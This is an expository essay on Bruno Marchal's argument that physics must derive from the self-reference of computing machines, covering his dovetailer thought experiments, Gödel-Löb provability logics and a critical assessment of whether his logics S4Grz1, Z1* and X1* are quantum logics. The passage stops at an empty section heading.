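# Bruno Marchal's derivation of quantum logic from self-reference, and his reading of Everett

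## The assumption Marchal starts from and the task it sets for physics

Bruno Marchal is a logician who worked at IRIDIA, an artificial-intelligence research institute in Brussels. He argues that if the human mind is a computation, physics cannot be the fundamental science, and its laws must follow from the theory of what computing machines can truly state about themselves. He looks for those laws in mathematical logic, starting from Kurt Gödel's formula that expresses, inside arithmetic, that a sentence has a proof. From this formula he constructs three systems of logic, S4Grz1, Z1* and X1*, and claims that they are quantum logics, the kind that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann drew from quantum mechanics. He also regards Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, as confirmation that the mind is a computation.

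The philosophical half of the work goes back to a 1988 conference paper. The longest text is a French report, *Conscience et Mécanisme*, dated 1994 in Marchal's list of publications. He wrote it as a thesis for Brussels but never defended it. In 1998 he defended a shorter thesis in Lille, *Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition*. Marchal (2004) described it, in a mailing-list message titled *Conscience et Mecanisme*, as a concise version of the report's last two sections. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004), a conference paper, presents the whole argument in English. Journal articles followed in 2013 and 2015. The second, *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (Marchal, 2015), explains the solution to a problem that the Lille thesis had left open.

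### The three parts of comp

Marchal calls his assumption comp, short for computationalism. It has three parts.

The first is the "yes doctor" hypothesis. A doctor offers to replace a patient's brain with a digital device that does the same job at some level of description. Under comp, there is at least one level at which the patient would notice no difference. That level may be a wiring diagram of the neurons or a simulation of every particle. Marchal allows what is replaced to extend beyond the skull, even to the whole galaxy, if a computer could simulate it. A brain that worked as a quantum computer would also satisfy comp, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly. Nobody can know for certain which level is right, so a patient who agrees to the operation is making a bet.

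The second part is Church's thesis, that all universal digital machines can compute the same functions. Marchal concludes from this that each can simulate any other exactly, if time does not matter. The third part is arithmetical realism, the view that statements about whole numbers are true or false independently of people and of any physical universe. This is weaker than the Pythagorean doctrine that only numbers exist.

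Marchal does not defend comp. In *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023), the English edition of his memoir, he keeps his opinion private and asks readers who reject the conclusion either to reject a premise or to find a mistake in the argument. Most people who reject a premise will probably reject the one about the digital brain. The computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye, who presented the work to French readers in *Pour la Science* (1998), thought arithmetical realism might be the premise to abandon, although he found it hard to reject when it covers only numbers and programs.

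### From duplication to a program that runs everything

Marchal's Universal Dovetailer Argument has eight steps and begins with teleportation. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller at the right level, destroys the body and sends the data to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveller. Under comp, the traveller survives. Marchal uses two diaries to separate the first-person view from the third-person view. The traveller carries one diary, which is destroyed and rebuilt with the body, and its contents define the first-person view. An outside observer keeps the other, which gives the third-person view. If the machine in Helsinki waits a year to rebuild the traveller, only the observer's diary will record the delay.

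Suppose now that the data go to both Washington and Moscow. The observer can predict everything that will happen: one traveller will step out in each city. The traveller, still in Brussels, cannot predict the next entry in the diary. One copy will write "Washington" and the other "Moscow", and neither will write that it feels it is in both cities. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and more information about the machines would not remove it.

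He gives each city a probability of ½, by symmetry, and admits that he does so to simplify the presentation. The argument needs only some measure of the traveller's uncertainty, together with three claims about what leaves that measure unchanged:

- A delay in one city makes no difference, because the traveller cannot feel it.
- Sparing the original makes no difference either. If the Brussels machine scans without destroying and a copy appears in Amsterdam, the case is a duplication between Brussels and Amsterdam with no delay at the Brussels end.
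- A simulated Washington will do as well as the real one, for as long as the simulation is good enough, since comp allows the traveller's brain and its inputs to be digital.

The seventh step introduces the Universal Dovetailer, a program that generates and runs all programs. It cannot run them one after another, because some never stop and no mechanical test can identify all of those in advance. It therefore runs a little of program 1, then a little of programs 1 and 2, then a little of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on forever. Delahaye reports that Marchal has written such programs, which are easy to write but have to be stopped long before they produce anything interesting.

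Suppose the physical universe is large enough and lasts long enough for a dovetailer to run forever. By comp, a person about to drop a pen is in a state that some program can reach. The dovetailer reaches that state infinitely often and continues it in every way that a program can. Delays and simulation make no difference, so the person is in the same position as the traveller in Brussels, with copies scattered throughout the dovetailer's run. What the person should expect to see depends on the relative weights of these continuations. If pens reliably fall, it must be because they fall in nearly all of the histories, by weight, that pass through such states. Marchal concludes that physics is a measure on computational histories as seen from within.

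Defining the measure is difficult. Delahaye imagines a machine that intercepts the traveller's data and produces a new copy every hour, without end. It is unclear what chance the traveller has of waking up as copy number 1,432. The copies cannot all be equally likely, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to one, and the irrelevance of delay removes the obvious reason for favouring the early copies. Marchal instead puts the measure on complete, infinite histories, after grouping together those that count as the same. He concedes that this grouping is hard to define.

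In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) proposes a way to weight programs. He groups programs that agree in their first k steps, including how they would have responded had things been different. Each program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), and the measure of a group is the total weight of all programs that eventually run one of its members. The formula is definite, but to get probabilities for experiences, as Standish acknowledges, one must restrict it to conscious programs, and nobody has a test for which programs are conscious.

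### The disputed eighth step

Someone could still keep both comp and ordinary physics by supposing that the universe is too small to run a dovetailer. In his eighth step, the Movie Graph Argument, Marchal tries to rule this out by arguing that consciousness does not depend on physical activity. He imagines an artificial brain whose parts exchange light signals and which is filmed during some experience. The connections are then cut and the film is projected onto the parts, so that each lights up as before. The physical activity is the same, but the brain no longer performs the computation. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, independently found the same conflict with a machine called Olympia, which replays recorded states and carries idle machinery that would take over if anything went differently. He concluded that the computational theory of consciousness must be rejected,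 whereas Marchal keeps comp and rejects the claim that consciousness depends on matter. Standish, who helped to translate Marchal's memoir, objects that the conflict arises only in a single classical-like universe. In a multiverse the alternatives happen somewhere, so Olympia's spare machinery is not idle. He still accepts Marchal's conclusion about physics, because a multiverse already contains all possible human experiences and the first seven steps therefore apply to it.

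Other philosophers deny that Olympia is a problem for computationalism. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia does not really compute, because its input is not an active cause of what it does. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm with the actual computations. If such replies also work against the film, someone who accepts comp and lives in a small universe can still treat physics as fundamental. But if the eighth step holds, the dovetailer does not need a computer. Every stage of its run corresponds to a true statement about numbers, and by arithmetical realism those statements are true whether or not anything runs.

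### Why Marchal interviews a machine

The argument gives the source that the laws of physics must have if comp is true, but it does not produce any of those laws. To produce one directly, Marchal would have to calculate the measure. He looks instead for the logic of its extreme case, probability one. Certainty is easier to define than other probabilities because the definition requires no numbers. A proposition is certain if there is at least one continuation and the proposition holds in all of them. Without the first condition, a person with no continuation would be certain of everything, including contradictions.

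Marchal had described the traveller as a consistent set of beliefs, to which the trip adds one more, such as "I am in Moscow". He can therefore replace the traveller with a theorem-proving machine whose beliefs are the sentences it proves. The machine's consistent extensions are the sets of sentences formed by adding to these beliefs without contradiction. Marchal "interviews" the machine by working out which statements about its own proofs and extensions it can prove, and which are true. Gödel's completeness theorem provides the link to certainty, since it implies that the machine proves a sentence exactly when that sentence belongs to every complete and consistent extension of its beliefs.

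Replacing probability one with truth in every case makes the problem tractable, but the two are not quite the same. An endless series of fair coin tosses will contain a head with probability one, although a series of nothing but tails is possible. Certainties also don't settle the remaining probabilities. The traveller can be certain of arriving in one of the two cities without knowing whether the probability of Moscow is ½. The most serious gap is between two kinds of extension. An arithmetical theory's extensions are sets of sentences about numbers, while the traveller's are futures in the run of a dovetailer. Marchal asserts that the two correspond, but the thought experiments do not prove it.

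### What a machine can prove about its own proofs

The standard example of such a machine is one that derives the theorems of Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, including induction. Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number, so that "this number codes a proof of that sentence" becomes a statement of arithmetic that anyone can check mechanically. The provability predicate is true of a sentence when some number codes a proof of it. In the notation of modal logic, □A means "the machine proves A", and ◇A, an abbreviation of ¬□¬A, means "A is consistent for the machine". ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for any trivial truth, so ¬□⊥, or equivalently ◇⊤, means that the machine is consistent.

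Marchal considers only machines that are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. He offers no method for recognising one and simply restricts the discussion to them. Their provability predicate obeys three conditions that the logician Martin Löb isolated:

- If the machine proves A, it also proves □A. Logicians call this rule necessitation.
- The machine proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- The machine proves □A → □□A.

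Another tool is Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property expressible in the language of arithmetic, the lemma supplies a sentence provably equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel applied it to unprovability. By his second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove the true statement of its own consistency, ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem generalises this. Every instance of □A → A is true of a sound machine, but Löb showed that the machine proves □A → A only when it proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the derivation. Suppose the machine proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence B that the machine proves equivalent to □B → A. Using the first two conditions, the machine proves □B → (□□B → □A). The third condition gives □B → □□B, so the machine proves □B → □A. Combining this with □A → A, it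 proves □B → A, which is equivalent to B. It therefore proves B, hence □B, and hence A.

If A is ⊥, the sentence □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that the machine is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a machine that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Marchal calls machines to which the theorem applies "modest", a word he takes from the logician Rohit Parikh. They prove that any proof they have of A is correct only if they also prove A itself.

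In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that two modal logics capture everything of this sort that one can express with □ and the ordinary connectives. Most logicians call them GL and GLS. Marchal uses the names G and G*, which he traces in *COMP, Quantum Logic and Gleason's Theorem* (2009) to books by George Boolos and Raymond Smullyan. G's axioms are the classical tautologies, the second of Löb's conditions and the formula □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in modal form. Its rules are modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) and necessitation. Solovay's first theorem is that a formula belongs to G exactly when the machine can prove it whatever arithmetical sentences replace its letters.

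G* does the same for truth. Its axioms are the theorems of G and every formula □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Solovay proved that its theorems are exactly the formulas that are true under every choice of arithmetical sentences. G* excludes the necessitation rule, which would make it inconsistent. Necessitation would turn □⊥ → ⊥ into □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's formula would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥. The formulas in G* but not in G, such as ¬□⊥, give Marchal an exact domain of truths about a machine that the machine cannot prove.

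A mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula belongs to either logic. For G, the procedure uses finite trees of "worlds" joined by arrows. Each sentence letter is true or false at each world, and these worlds have nothing to do with Everett's. The lecture notes *The Logic of Provability* define the trees as having a single root from which every other world can be reached. No arrow leads from a world to itself, and if arrows lead from one world to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also leads from the first to the third. Separate branches never rejoin. At a given world, □A is true if A is true at every world to which an arrow leads, and ◇A is true if A is true at at least one of them. The theorems of G are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such tree.

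One example has three worlds, a, b and c, with arrows from a to b, from b to c, and from a to c. No arrow leaves c, so there is no world beyond it at which A could fail or hold. Every formula □A is therefore true at c, even □⊥, and every ◇A is false, even ◇⊤. Consistency, written ◇⊤ or equivalently ¬□⊥, is true at a and b but false at c, so it is not a theorem of G. The second incompleteness theorem, ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤, holds at all three worlds. It holds at c because ◇⊤ is false there, and at a and b because each has an arrow to c, where ◇⊤ is false.

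The same kind of picture explains why Löb's formula never fails in a finite tree. If □A is false at some world, an arrow leads from it to at least one world where A is false. Because the tree is finite, we can choose such a world with no arrows to further worlds where A is false. There □A is true and A is false, so □A → A is false, which makes □(□A → A) false at the first world.

Solovay proved that a formula belongs to G* exactly when G proves it from the assumptions □B → B, one for each part □B in the formula. For example, ¬□⊥ belongs to G* because it follows immediately from the only such assumption, □⊥ → ⊥.

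Marchal cannot use □ by itself as his notion of certainty because of worlds like c, which logicians call dead ends. At a dead end, □ holds of every statement, so even contradictions would count as certain. Every finite tree has a dead end, and the machine cannot prove ◇⊤, the statement that would rule dead ends out. Marchal therefore has to add ◇⊤ to the definition of certainty himself.

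## How Marchal builds three logics from a machine's statements about itself

The provability predicate describes the machine from the outside. When a machine proves something about □, it is reasoning about code numbers, much as a patient might discuss a scan of their own brain with a surgeon. Marchal's thought experiments depend on the difference between that view and the traveller's own, so he also needs a first-person view that the machine can reason about. He gets it by adding conditions to □A, which gives three new boxes:

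| Box | Definition | Marchal's reading | Its logic for Σ1 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| [k]A | □A ∧ A | A is knowable | S4Grz1 |
| [o]A | □A ∧ ◇⊤ | A is observable | Z1* |
| [s]A | □A ∧ ◇⊤ ∧ A | A is sensible | X1* |

### The knower, the observer and sensation

The first definition comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Theaetetus proposes to Socrates that knowledge is true opinion. Marchal takes the machine's opinions to be what it proves, so the machine knows A when it proves A and A is true. Marchal (2015) explains that provability alone is not enough because it does not obey the usual axioms for knowledge. Whatever someone knows must be true, but the machine cannot prove □A → A in general. It can prove [k]A → A, because □A ∧ A → A is a tautology.

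Socrates rejects the definition in the dialogue because a true opinion can be a matter of luck, and most philosophers since have agreed with him. The objection is weaker for a machine whose opinions all come with proofs. In his 2004 paper, Marchal instead argues that anyone who rejects the definition is implicitly claiming to be able to tell waking from dreaming, which comp rules out. This does not follow, because someone can think that knowledge requires more than true belief and still admit that nobody can be certain of being awake.

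The machine can write the sentence □A ∧ A for each sentence A, but it has no single predicate for everything it knows. If it had one, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence K equivalent to "the machine does not know K". If K were false, the machine would know K, so K would be true. K must therefore be true, and because the machine can follow this reasoning, it proves K. It then knows K, which makes K false. Marchal concludes that the knower cannot identify itself with any machine it can describe, and he suggests that this may explain why people are reluctant to accept a digital brain.

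The observer's box comes from the operation. A patient who says yes to the doctor is betting on waking up, and the machine's equivalent is a bet on its own consistency, which it cannot prove. In 2004 Marchal wrote the definition as □A ∧ ◇A, which is equivalent to □A ∧ ◇⊤ because if A holds at every world that an arrow leads to, and there is at least one such world, then A holds at one of them. The box for sensation combines the other two, so it describes a bet that is also correct.

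For a sound machine, □ and the three new boxes are true of exactly the same sentences. G* contains both □A → A and ◇⊤, so adding A or ◇⊤ to □A changes nothing. But the machine cannot prove that the boxes agree. To prove that □A always implies [k]A, it would have to prove □A → A for every A. To prove that □⊤ implies [o]⊤, it would have to prove its own consistency.

### Why certainty must imply possibility

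In one of Marchal's examples, the machines in Washington and Moscow both serve the traveller coffee on arrival. Before leaving, the traveller can be certain of getting coffee but not of which city it will be in, provided at least one machine works.

If A has probability one, ¬A has probability zero, so A and ¬A cannot both be certain. A logic of probability one must therefore satisfy □A → ◇A, meaning that whatever is certain is possible. This formula is not in G, because Gödel's □ fails it at dead ends. Although Marchal mistakenly wrote in 2004 that G* lacks it too, it follows from □A → A and A → ◇A, which are both in G*. So the formula is already true of Gödel's □ for a sound machine, but the machine cannot prove it.

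Adding ◇⊤ fixes this. At a dead end, [o]A is false for every A, so nothing is certain. Everywhere else, [o]A has the same truth value as □A. The machine can now prove [o]A → ¬[o]¬A, because if both [o]A and [o]¬A were true, the machine would prove both A and ¬A, and ◇⊤ would be false. The formula also holds for [k] and [s], because A and ¬A cannot both be true.

### The loss of necessitation

With this repair, Marchal loses necessitation, the standard rule of modal logic that makes [o]A a theorem whenever A is. Let Z be the logic of what the machine can prove about [o], and Z* the logic of what is true about it, with no restriction yet on the sentence letters. The rule fails in Z because the trivial truth ⊤ is a theorem but [o]⊤ is not. The formula [o]⊤ is equivalent to ◇⊤, the statement that the machine is consistent, which the machine cannot prove. The rule also fails in Z*. There [o]⊤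 is a theorem, because the machine is in fact consistent, but [o][o]⊤ is not, because it would require the machine to prove [o]⊤ and therefore its own consistency.

The same example shows how boxes that agree about every sentence can obey different laws. □□⊤ is true, since the machine proves ⊤ and can prove that it does, but [o][o]⊤ is false. The difference between □ and [o] matters for the inner box because the machine has to reason about it. Necessitation fails for [s] for the same reason. It holds for [k], because a machine that proves A can also prove □A, and hence □A ∧ A.

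Joseph Knight (2013) asked Marchal how he obtained the logics in the discussion-group thread *The 12 systems*. When Knight realised the following year that necessitation fails, he joked that they had left "the cozy confines of Kripke's multiverse", meaning the worlds and arrows introduced by the logician Saul Kripke. Necessitation always holds in a Kripke model, because a formula true at every world is also true at every world that an arrow leads to. Marchal replied that losing it was "a good thing". He thought the computations close to a given state should form something more like a continuum, which Kripke's worlds do not fit well.

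He uses neighbourhood models instead, which go back to Dana Scott and Richard Montague. Each world in such a model has a collection of sets of worlds, and "box A" is true at that world if the set of worlds where A is true is in the collection. A dead end can have an empty collection, so nothing is certain there. Marchal told Knight that his 1994 report shows that the theorems of the unstarred logics hold in models of this kind, but does not prove that everything true in all such models is a theorem. The starred logics need sequences of models. None of this produces a continuum. Necessitation fails for [o] even on a tree with two worlds, so its failure is weak evidence that the underlying structure is continuous.

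### Restricting the letters to what the dovetailer reaches

So far the sentence letters can stand for any arithmetical sentence. Marchal argues that physics comes from states the Universal Dovetailer reaches, and he translates "reachable by the dovetailer" as "true Σ1 sentence". "Program 12 eventually enters this state" is a Σ1 sentence. If it is true, running the program long enough will show it, and the machine can turn a record of the run into a proof.

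The machine can also prove this about every Σ1 sentence p, in the form p → □p. Showing that it can is one of the more laborious steps in proofs of Gödel's second theorem. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a proof of this step, verified by the proof checker Lean, that works even for theories with much less induction than Peano Arithmetic.

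Adding the axiom p → □p to G, for letters only, gives the logic V. Albert Visser proved in 1981 that V is complete. *The Σ1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014), which calls the logic GLV, states the theorem this way: a formula belongs to the logic exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves it for every choice of Σ1 sentences as its letters. *Hard Provability Logics* (2019) gives the corresponding result for the logic V*, with truth in place of provability. The finite trees still work as a test for V, provided a letter true at one world stays true at every world further along.

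The new axiom has to be limited to sentence letters. If p means that a program reaches some state, ¬p means that it never does, which can be true even if the machine can't prove it. Substituting ◇⊤ for p would make the machine prove ◇⊤ → □◇⊤. By the second incompleteness theorem, it also proves ◇⊤ → ¬□◇⊤, so it would prove its own inconsistency.

Peano Arithmetic proves p → □p for every Σ1 sentence p, whether or not human minds are computations. Marchal therefore overstates the formula's meaning by describing it as comp written in the machine's language. He uses comp earlier, when he decides to consider only Σ1 sentences, and that decision depends on the dovetailer argument.

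### The formula Marchal names after Schrödinger

Marchal's most important formula is p → [o]¬[o]¬p. Roughly, if p is true, then it is certain that p is possible. To derive it, we first rewrite "possible" in terms of □. By definition, ¬[o]¬p is ¬(□¬p ∧ ◇⊤), which is equivalent to ◇p ∨ □⊥: either p is consistent for the machine or the machine is inconsistent. The derivation for a letter p is then:

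1. p → □p. This is the axiom that V adds to G.
2. □p → (◇p ∨ □⊥). If the machine proves p, then either it does not prove ¬p or it proves a contradiction.
3. p → (◇p ∨ □⊥), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □p → □(◇p ∨ □⊥), from line 3, by necessitation for □ and Löb's second condition.
5. p → □(◇p ∨ □⊥), from lines 1 and 4.
6. ◇⊤. This is in V* but not in V.
7. p → (□(◇p ∨ □⊥) ∧ ◇⊤), from lines 5 and 6.
8. p → [o]¬[o]¬p, by the definition of [o].

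The clause "or the machine is inconsistent" is essential. The corresponding formula for Gödel's box, p → □◇p, fails whenever p is true, because ◇p implies ◇⊤ and a consistent machine cannot prove ◇⊤. But it can prove the weaker statement ◇p ∨ □⊥ when p is a true Σ1 sentence.

The proof for [s] is almost the same. For [k] it is shorter, since ¬[k]¬p is equivalent to p ∨ ◇p and the proof needs only V. V also proves p → [k]p, so a letter p and "the machine knows p" are equivalent. This equivalence may be why Marchal passed over S4Grz1 in his Lille thesis. He admitted in a 2004 footnote that he had "missed badly" this logic because he wrongly thought that its modalities would collapse. They would collapse if A and [k]A were equivalent for every formula A, but the equivalence fails for some formulas. For example, if p is □⊥, then ¬p is true of a consistent machine, but the machine cannot prove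 ¬p and so does not know it.

Marchal calls p → [o]¬[o]¬p the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation". The name is misleading because Schrödinger's equation determines how a quantum state changes over time, given the energies involved, while Marchal's formula describes no change and contains no time, energy or amplitudes. It has the form of an axiom of the modal logic B, and its connection with quantum mechanics depends on Goldblatt's translation of orthologic into B.

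Apart from general facts about provability, the derivation needs only that the machine is consistent and can prove true Σ1 sentences. The formula does not hold for every sentence in the machine's language. For example, if p is [o]⊤, which is true, the right-hand side requires the machine to prove ◇◇⊤ ∨ □⊥. The machine cannot prove this, because it is false at world b in the earlier tree of three worlds, where b's only arrow leads to the dead end c.

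Marchal had expected the formula to appear for [o], since that box translates the conclusion of the dovetailer argument most directly. It appeared for all three boxes, and in 2004 he wrote that he did not know whether this was good or bad news for comp. The short proofs suggest that it is neither, because all three results come from p → □p and so are not three separate confirmations.

### How many logics there are, and what sensations have to do with them

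In 2004 Marchal counted twelve logics by applying each of the three new boxes to each of G, G*, V and V*. He reduced them to ten because G and G* give the same logic for [k], and so do V and V*. The formula □A → A separates G* from G, but [k]A → A is already provable, so the machine can also prove what is true about the knower in general. In 2013 he gave Knight a total of sixteen, which also includes G, G*, V and V* themselves, and the plain truth of p, counted once for all sentences and once for Σ1 sentences.

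Marchal bases his account of sensation on the division between what the machine can prove and what is true. Z1 and X1 contain what the machine can prove about [o] and [s] for Σ1 letters, and Z1* and X1* contain everything that is true about them. Others can check a proof, so Marchal treats what the machine can prove as communicable and associates it with quanta, the measurable and shareable side of physics. The formulas in Z1* but not Z1, and in X1* but not X1, are true of the machine, but it cannot justify them to anyone. He identifies these with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. He considers this an advantage over ordinary physics, which leaves the first person out.

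The simplest example is [o]⊤, which belongs to Z1* but not to Z1 because it is equivalent to the machine's consistency. This consistency is true and the machine cannot prove it, but it has none of the particular character of a sensation, and nothing in the logics would distinguish red from green. Truths that the machine cannot prove do resemble sensations, which people often find impossible to put into words, but Marchal needs a further argument to show that the two are the same.

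The formula named after Schrödinger causes another difficulty. Its derivation for [o] used ◇⊤, and the formula fails at a dead end where p is true, so it belongs to Z1* but not to Z1. This puts the formula that is supposed to lead to quantum logic on the incommunicable side, with the qualia. Marchal has noticed this and finds it natural, because he regards physics as a first-person view that many observers share. But then the division between Z1 and Z1* can no longer separate public physics from private sensation. S4Grz1 avoids the problem because the machine can prove the formula for [k].

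### Which of the logics have axioms

All of these logics are decidable. To test a formula containing [o], we replace each [o]A with □A ∧ ◇⊤, including nested ones, and check whether the result belongs to G, G*, V or V*. Marchal's web page *G, G\*, S4Grz, Z, …* offers programs from his 1994 report that test formulas in this way. If a formula is a theorem of G, they print an empty list. Otherwise, they give models in which it fails. The programs cover G, G*, S4Grz, Z and Z*, but not the versions for Σ1 letters.

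For unrestricted letters, S4Grz gives a short list of axioms for [k]. Under these axioms, [k] distributes over implication, what the machine knows is true, and the machine knows that it knows it. Another axiom, due to Andrzej Grzegorczyk, is [k]([k](A → [k]A) → A) → A. Boolos, Goldblatt, and Kuznetsov and Muravitsky independently showed that S4Grz is the right logic for [k]. Goldblatt also connected it with intuitionistic logic, the logic of L. E. J. Brouwer's constructive mathematics. Marchal compares his knower with Brouwer's idea of the mind.

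The Lille thesis left open the problem of finding axioms for the observer's logics. Eric Vandenbussche solved it in 2005. He showed in handwritten notes that the original box can be defined from the new one, because □A is equivalent to [o]A ∨ ¬[o]¬⊥. The second part, ¬[o]¬⊥, is equivalent to □⊥. If the machine is consistent, [o]A and □A have the same truth value. If it is inconsistent, □A and □⊥ are both true. The axioms of G can therefore be rewritten in terms of [o], which gives finite lists of axioms for Z, Z*, Z1 and Z1*. Marchal published the solution in his 2015 article.

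The method does not extend to [s]. Whenever A is false, [s]A is false too, whether or not the machine proves A, so the simple formula that recovers □ no longer works. Marchal told Knight in 2013 that he had no finite axioms for the X logics, and in March 2014 that little was known about them. His 2015 article ends with a series of open problems, and no solution for the X logics seems to have appeared since. The main results that Saitou and Noguchi checked in Lean are Gödel's two theorems and Solovay's theorem for G. These results support the foundations Marchal builds on but do not supply the missing axioms.

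In 2013 Marchal only conjectured that adding p → [k]p for letters to S4Grz would be enough for S4Grz1. The conjecture follows from standard completeness theorems. The theorems of V are the formulas true throughout all finite trees in which letters stay true once they become true. In such a tree, [k]A means that A holds at the present world and at all worlds beyond it, which is what an ordinary box means if every world also has an arrow to itself. S4Grz is the logic of finite trees with those extra arrows, and p → [k]p is the condition that letters stay true.

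## Whether the three logics are quantum logics

The formula p → [o]¬[o]¬p matters for physics only if it leads to a logic that statements about quantum experiments obey. Birkhoff and von Neumann described such a logic in 1936, starting from the way quantum mechanics represents statements such as "the electron's spin along the x direction is up".

### Statements as subspaces

In classical mechanics, the state of a particle consists of six numbers, three for its position and three for its momentum. A statement about the particle corresponds to the set of states in which the statement is true. "And", "or" and "not" then correspond to intersection, union and complement, which obey classical logic.

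A quantum state is a vector of length one in a Hilbert space, a kind of vector space in which lengths and angles are defined. States can be added to form new states, called superpositions. *Quantum Logics* (Dalla Chiara and Giuntini, 2008) explains that a statement that is certain in several states is also certain in every superposition of them. Birkhoff and von Neumann therefore represented a statement by a closed subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin.

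"And" is still intersection. "Not A" is the set of all vectors perpendicular to A, so a state gives A probability one exactly when it gives "not A" probability zero. "A or B" is the smallest subspace that contains both A and B, because a union of subspaces, such as two different lines, may not be a subspace. "A or B" can therefore be certain when neither A nor B is.

The Hilbert space for an electron's spin has two dimensions. "x-up" and "x-down" are perpendicular lines in it, and so are "y-up" and "y-down". The statement "y-up or y-down" covers the whole space and is always certain, so "x-up and (y-up or y-down)" is the same as "x-up". But the x-up line meets each of the y lines only at the zero vector, which is not a state, so "x-up and y-up" and "x-up and y-down" are both impossible. The distributive law, which allows us to infer (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) from A ∧ (B ∨ C), fails here because the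 premise can be certain while the conclusion is impossible.

Negation also behaves differently than in classical and intuitionistic logic, where B implies ¬A if A and B can't be true together. *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (2022), which applies quantum-style negation to words like "might", drops this law. The spin example violates it too, because x-up and y-up exclude each other but y-up does not imply x-down.

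### Orthologic and the orthomodular law

Orthologic keeps the other familiar rules for "and" and "not". A ∧ B implies A and implies B, and whatever implies both A and B implies A ∧ B. A and ¬¬A imply each other. A ∧ ¬A implies everything. If A implies B, then ¬B implies ¬A. "A or B" abbreviates ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). The algebras that obey these rules are called ortholattices. *The Goldblatt Translation Between Orthologic and KTB, Revisited* (Almeida, 2023) describes their axioms as those of Boolean algebra without distributivity.

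The subspaces of a Hilbert space also satisfy the orthomodular law, which Husimi pointed out. If A implies B, then B is equivalent to A ∨ (¬A ∧ B). This is a weak form of distributivity, and some ortholattices violate it. The smallest that does has six elements: 0, 1, a, b and the negations of a and b, with a below b. Nothing except 0 lies below both ¬a and b, so a ∨ (¬a ∧ b) is a, not b.

The modular law is stronger, stating that if A implies C, then A ∨ (B ∧ C) is equivalent to (A ∨ B) ∧ C. It holds for subspaces in finitely many dimensions but not in infinitely many, while the orthomodular law holds in both cases. Harding and Wang (2021), in *Logical Aspects of Quantum Structures*, report a theorem by Amemiya and Araki that links the orthomodular law to Hilbert spaces, the spaces used in quantum mechanics. Among spaces with lengths and angles, the Hilbert spaces are exactly those in which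 the subspaces equal to their own double complement obey the orthomodular law. Harding and Wang also list as open whether an algorithm can decide which equations hold in all orthomodular lattices. Such algorithms exist for orthologic and for all of Marchal's logics.

### Goldblatt's translation

Marchal's route from his formula to quantum logic is a theorem by Robert Goldblatt. Goldblatt (1974), in *Semantic analysis of orthologic*, translated orthologic into the modal logic B. Let [b] be the box of B, and let ⟨b⟩A, "A is possible", abbreviate ¬[b]¬A. The axioms of B, besides the classical tautologies, are:

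- [b](A → C) → ([b]A → [b]C)
- [b]A → A
- A → [b]⟨b⟩A

They hold for every formula, and the rules are modus ponens and necessitation. The translation g works as follows:

- g(p) = [b]⟨b⟩p, for a letter p
- g(¬A) = [b]¬g(A)
- g(A ∧ C) = g(A) ∧ g(C)

Goldblatt's theorem is that A implies C in orthologic exactly when g(A) → g(C) is a theorem of B.

Dalla Chiara and Giuntini describe a natural physical reading of the models of B. The worlds are quantum states, and an arrow joins two states if they are not perpendicular, so a measurement can turn one into the other. Every state has an arrow to itself, and every arrow runs both ways. The axiom A → [b]⟨b⟩A expresses the second property. If A is true at a world, then every world one step away has an arrow back to a world where A is true.

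The theorem needs this axiom for every formula. For example, the rule that p implies ¬¬p translates to [b]⟨b⟩p → [b]¬[b]¬[b]⟨b⟩p, which is the axiom applied to the formula [b]⟨b⟩p, not to the letter p. The theorem also uses necessitation. To show that ¬C implies ¬A whenever A implies C, we start with the theorem g(A) → g(C), take the contrapositive ¬g(C) → ¬g(A), and then put a box in front.

In Marchal's three logics, the third axiom holds only for sentence letters, and Z1* and X1* also lack the rule of necessitation. Goldblatt's theorem therefore does not apply to any of the three.

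### What Marchal claims

Marchal knew about both gaps in 2004 and called his systems "quasi-quantum" modal logics for this reason. He argued that the formula for letters was still enough to apply Goldblatt's translation in reverse, so that for each of S4Grz1, Z1* and X1*, the formulas A whose translation g(A) is a theorem should form an "arithmetical quantum logic". He described the three results as an "embryo of a confirmation" of comp. He left open whether they obeyed the modular law, the orthomodular law or something else, and whether they violated Bell's inequality. He conjectured that a quantum computer could be defined in them. The paper does not translate any particular law of orthologic.

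Marchal's later statements are more confident. When Greindl (2009) asked him on a mailing list whether he had already arrived at a quantum logic, he said yes and added that the loss of necessitation made the logics more complex and richer. Marchal (2018) wrote that "we have got already the quantum logics of the quanta and of the qualia", provided one accepts some definitions.

The observer's box superficially resembles the box of B, but the resemblance fails when we translate a negation. For a sound machine, [o]A → A is true, and so is p → [o]⟨o⟩p for letters. Marchal also told Knight that the box had lost "transitivity", the law [o]A → [o][o]A, which is not a theorem of B either.

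### Testing the translation on trees

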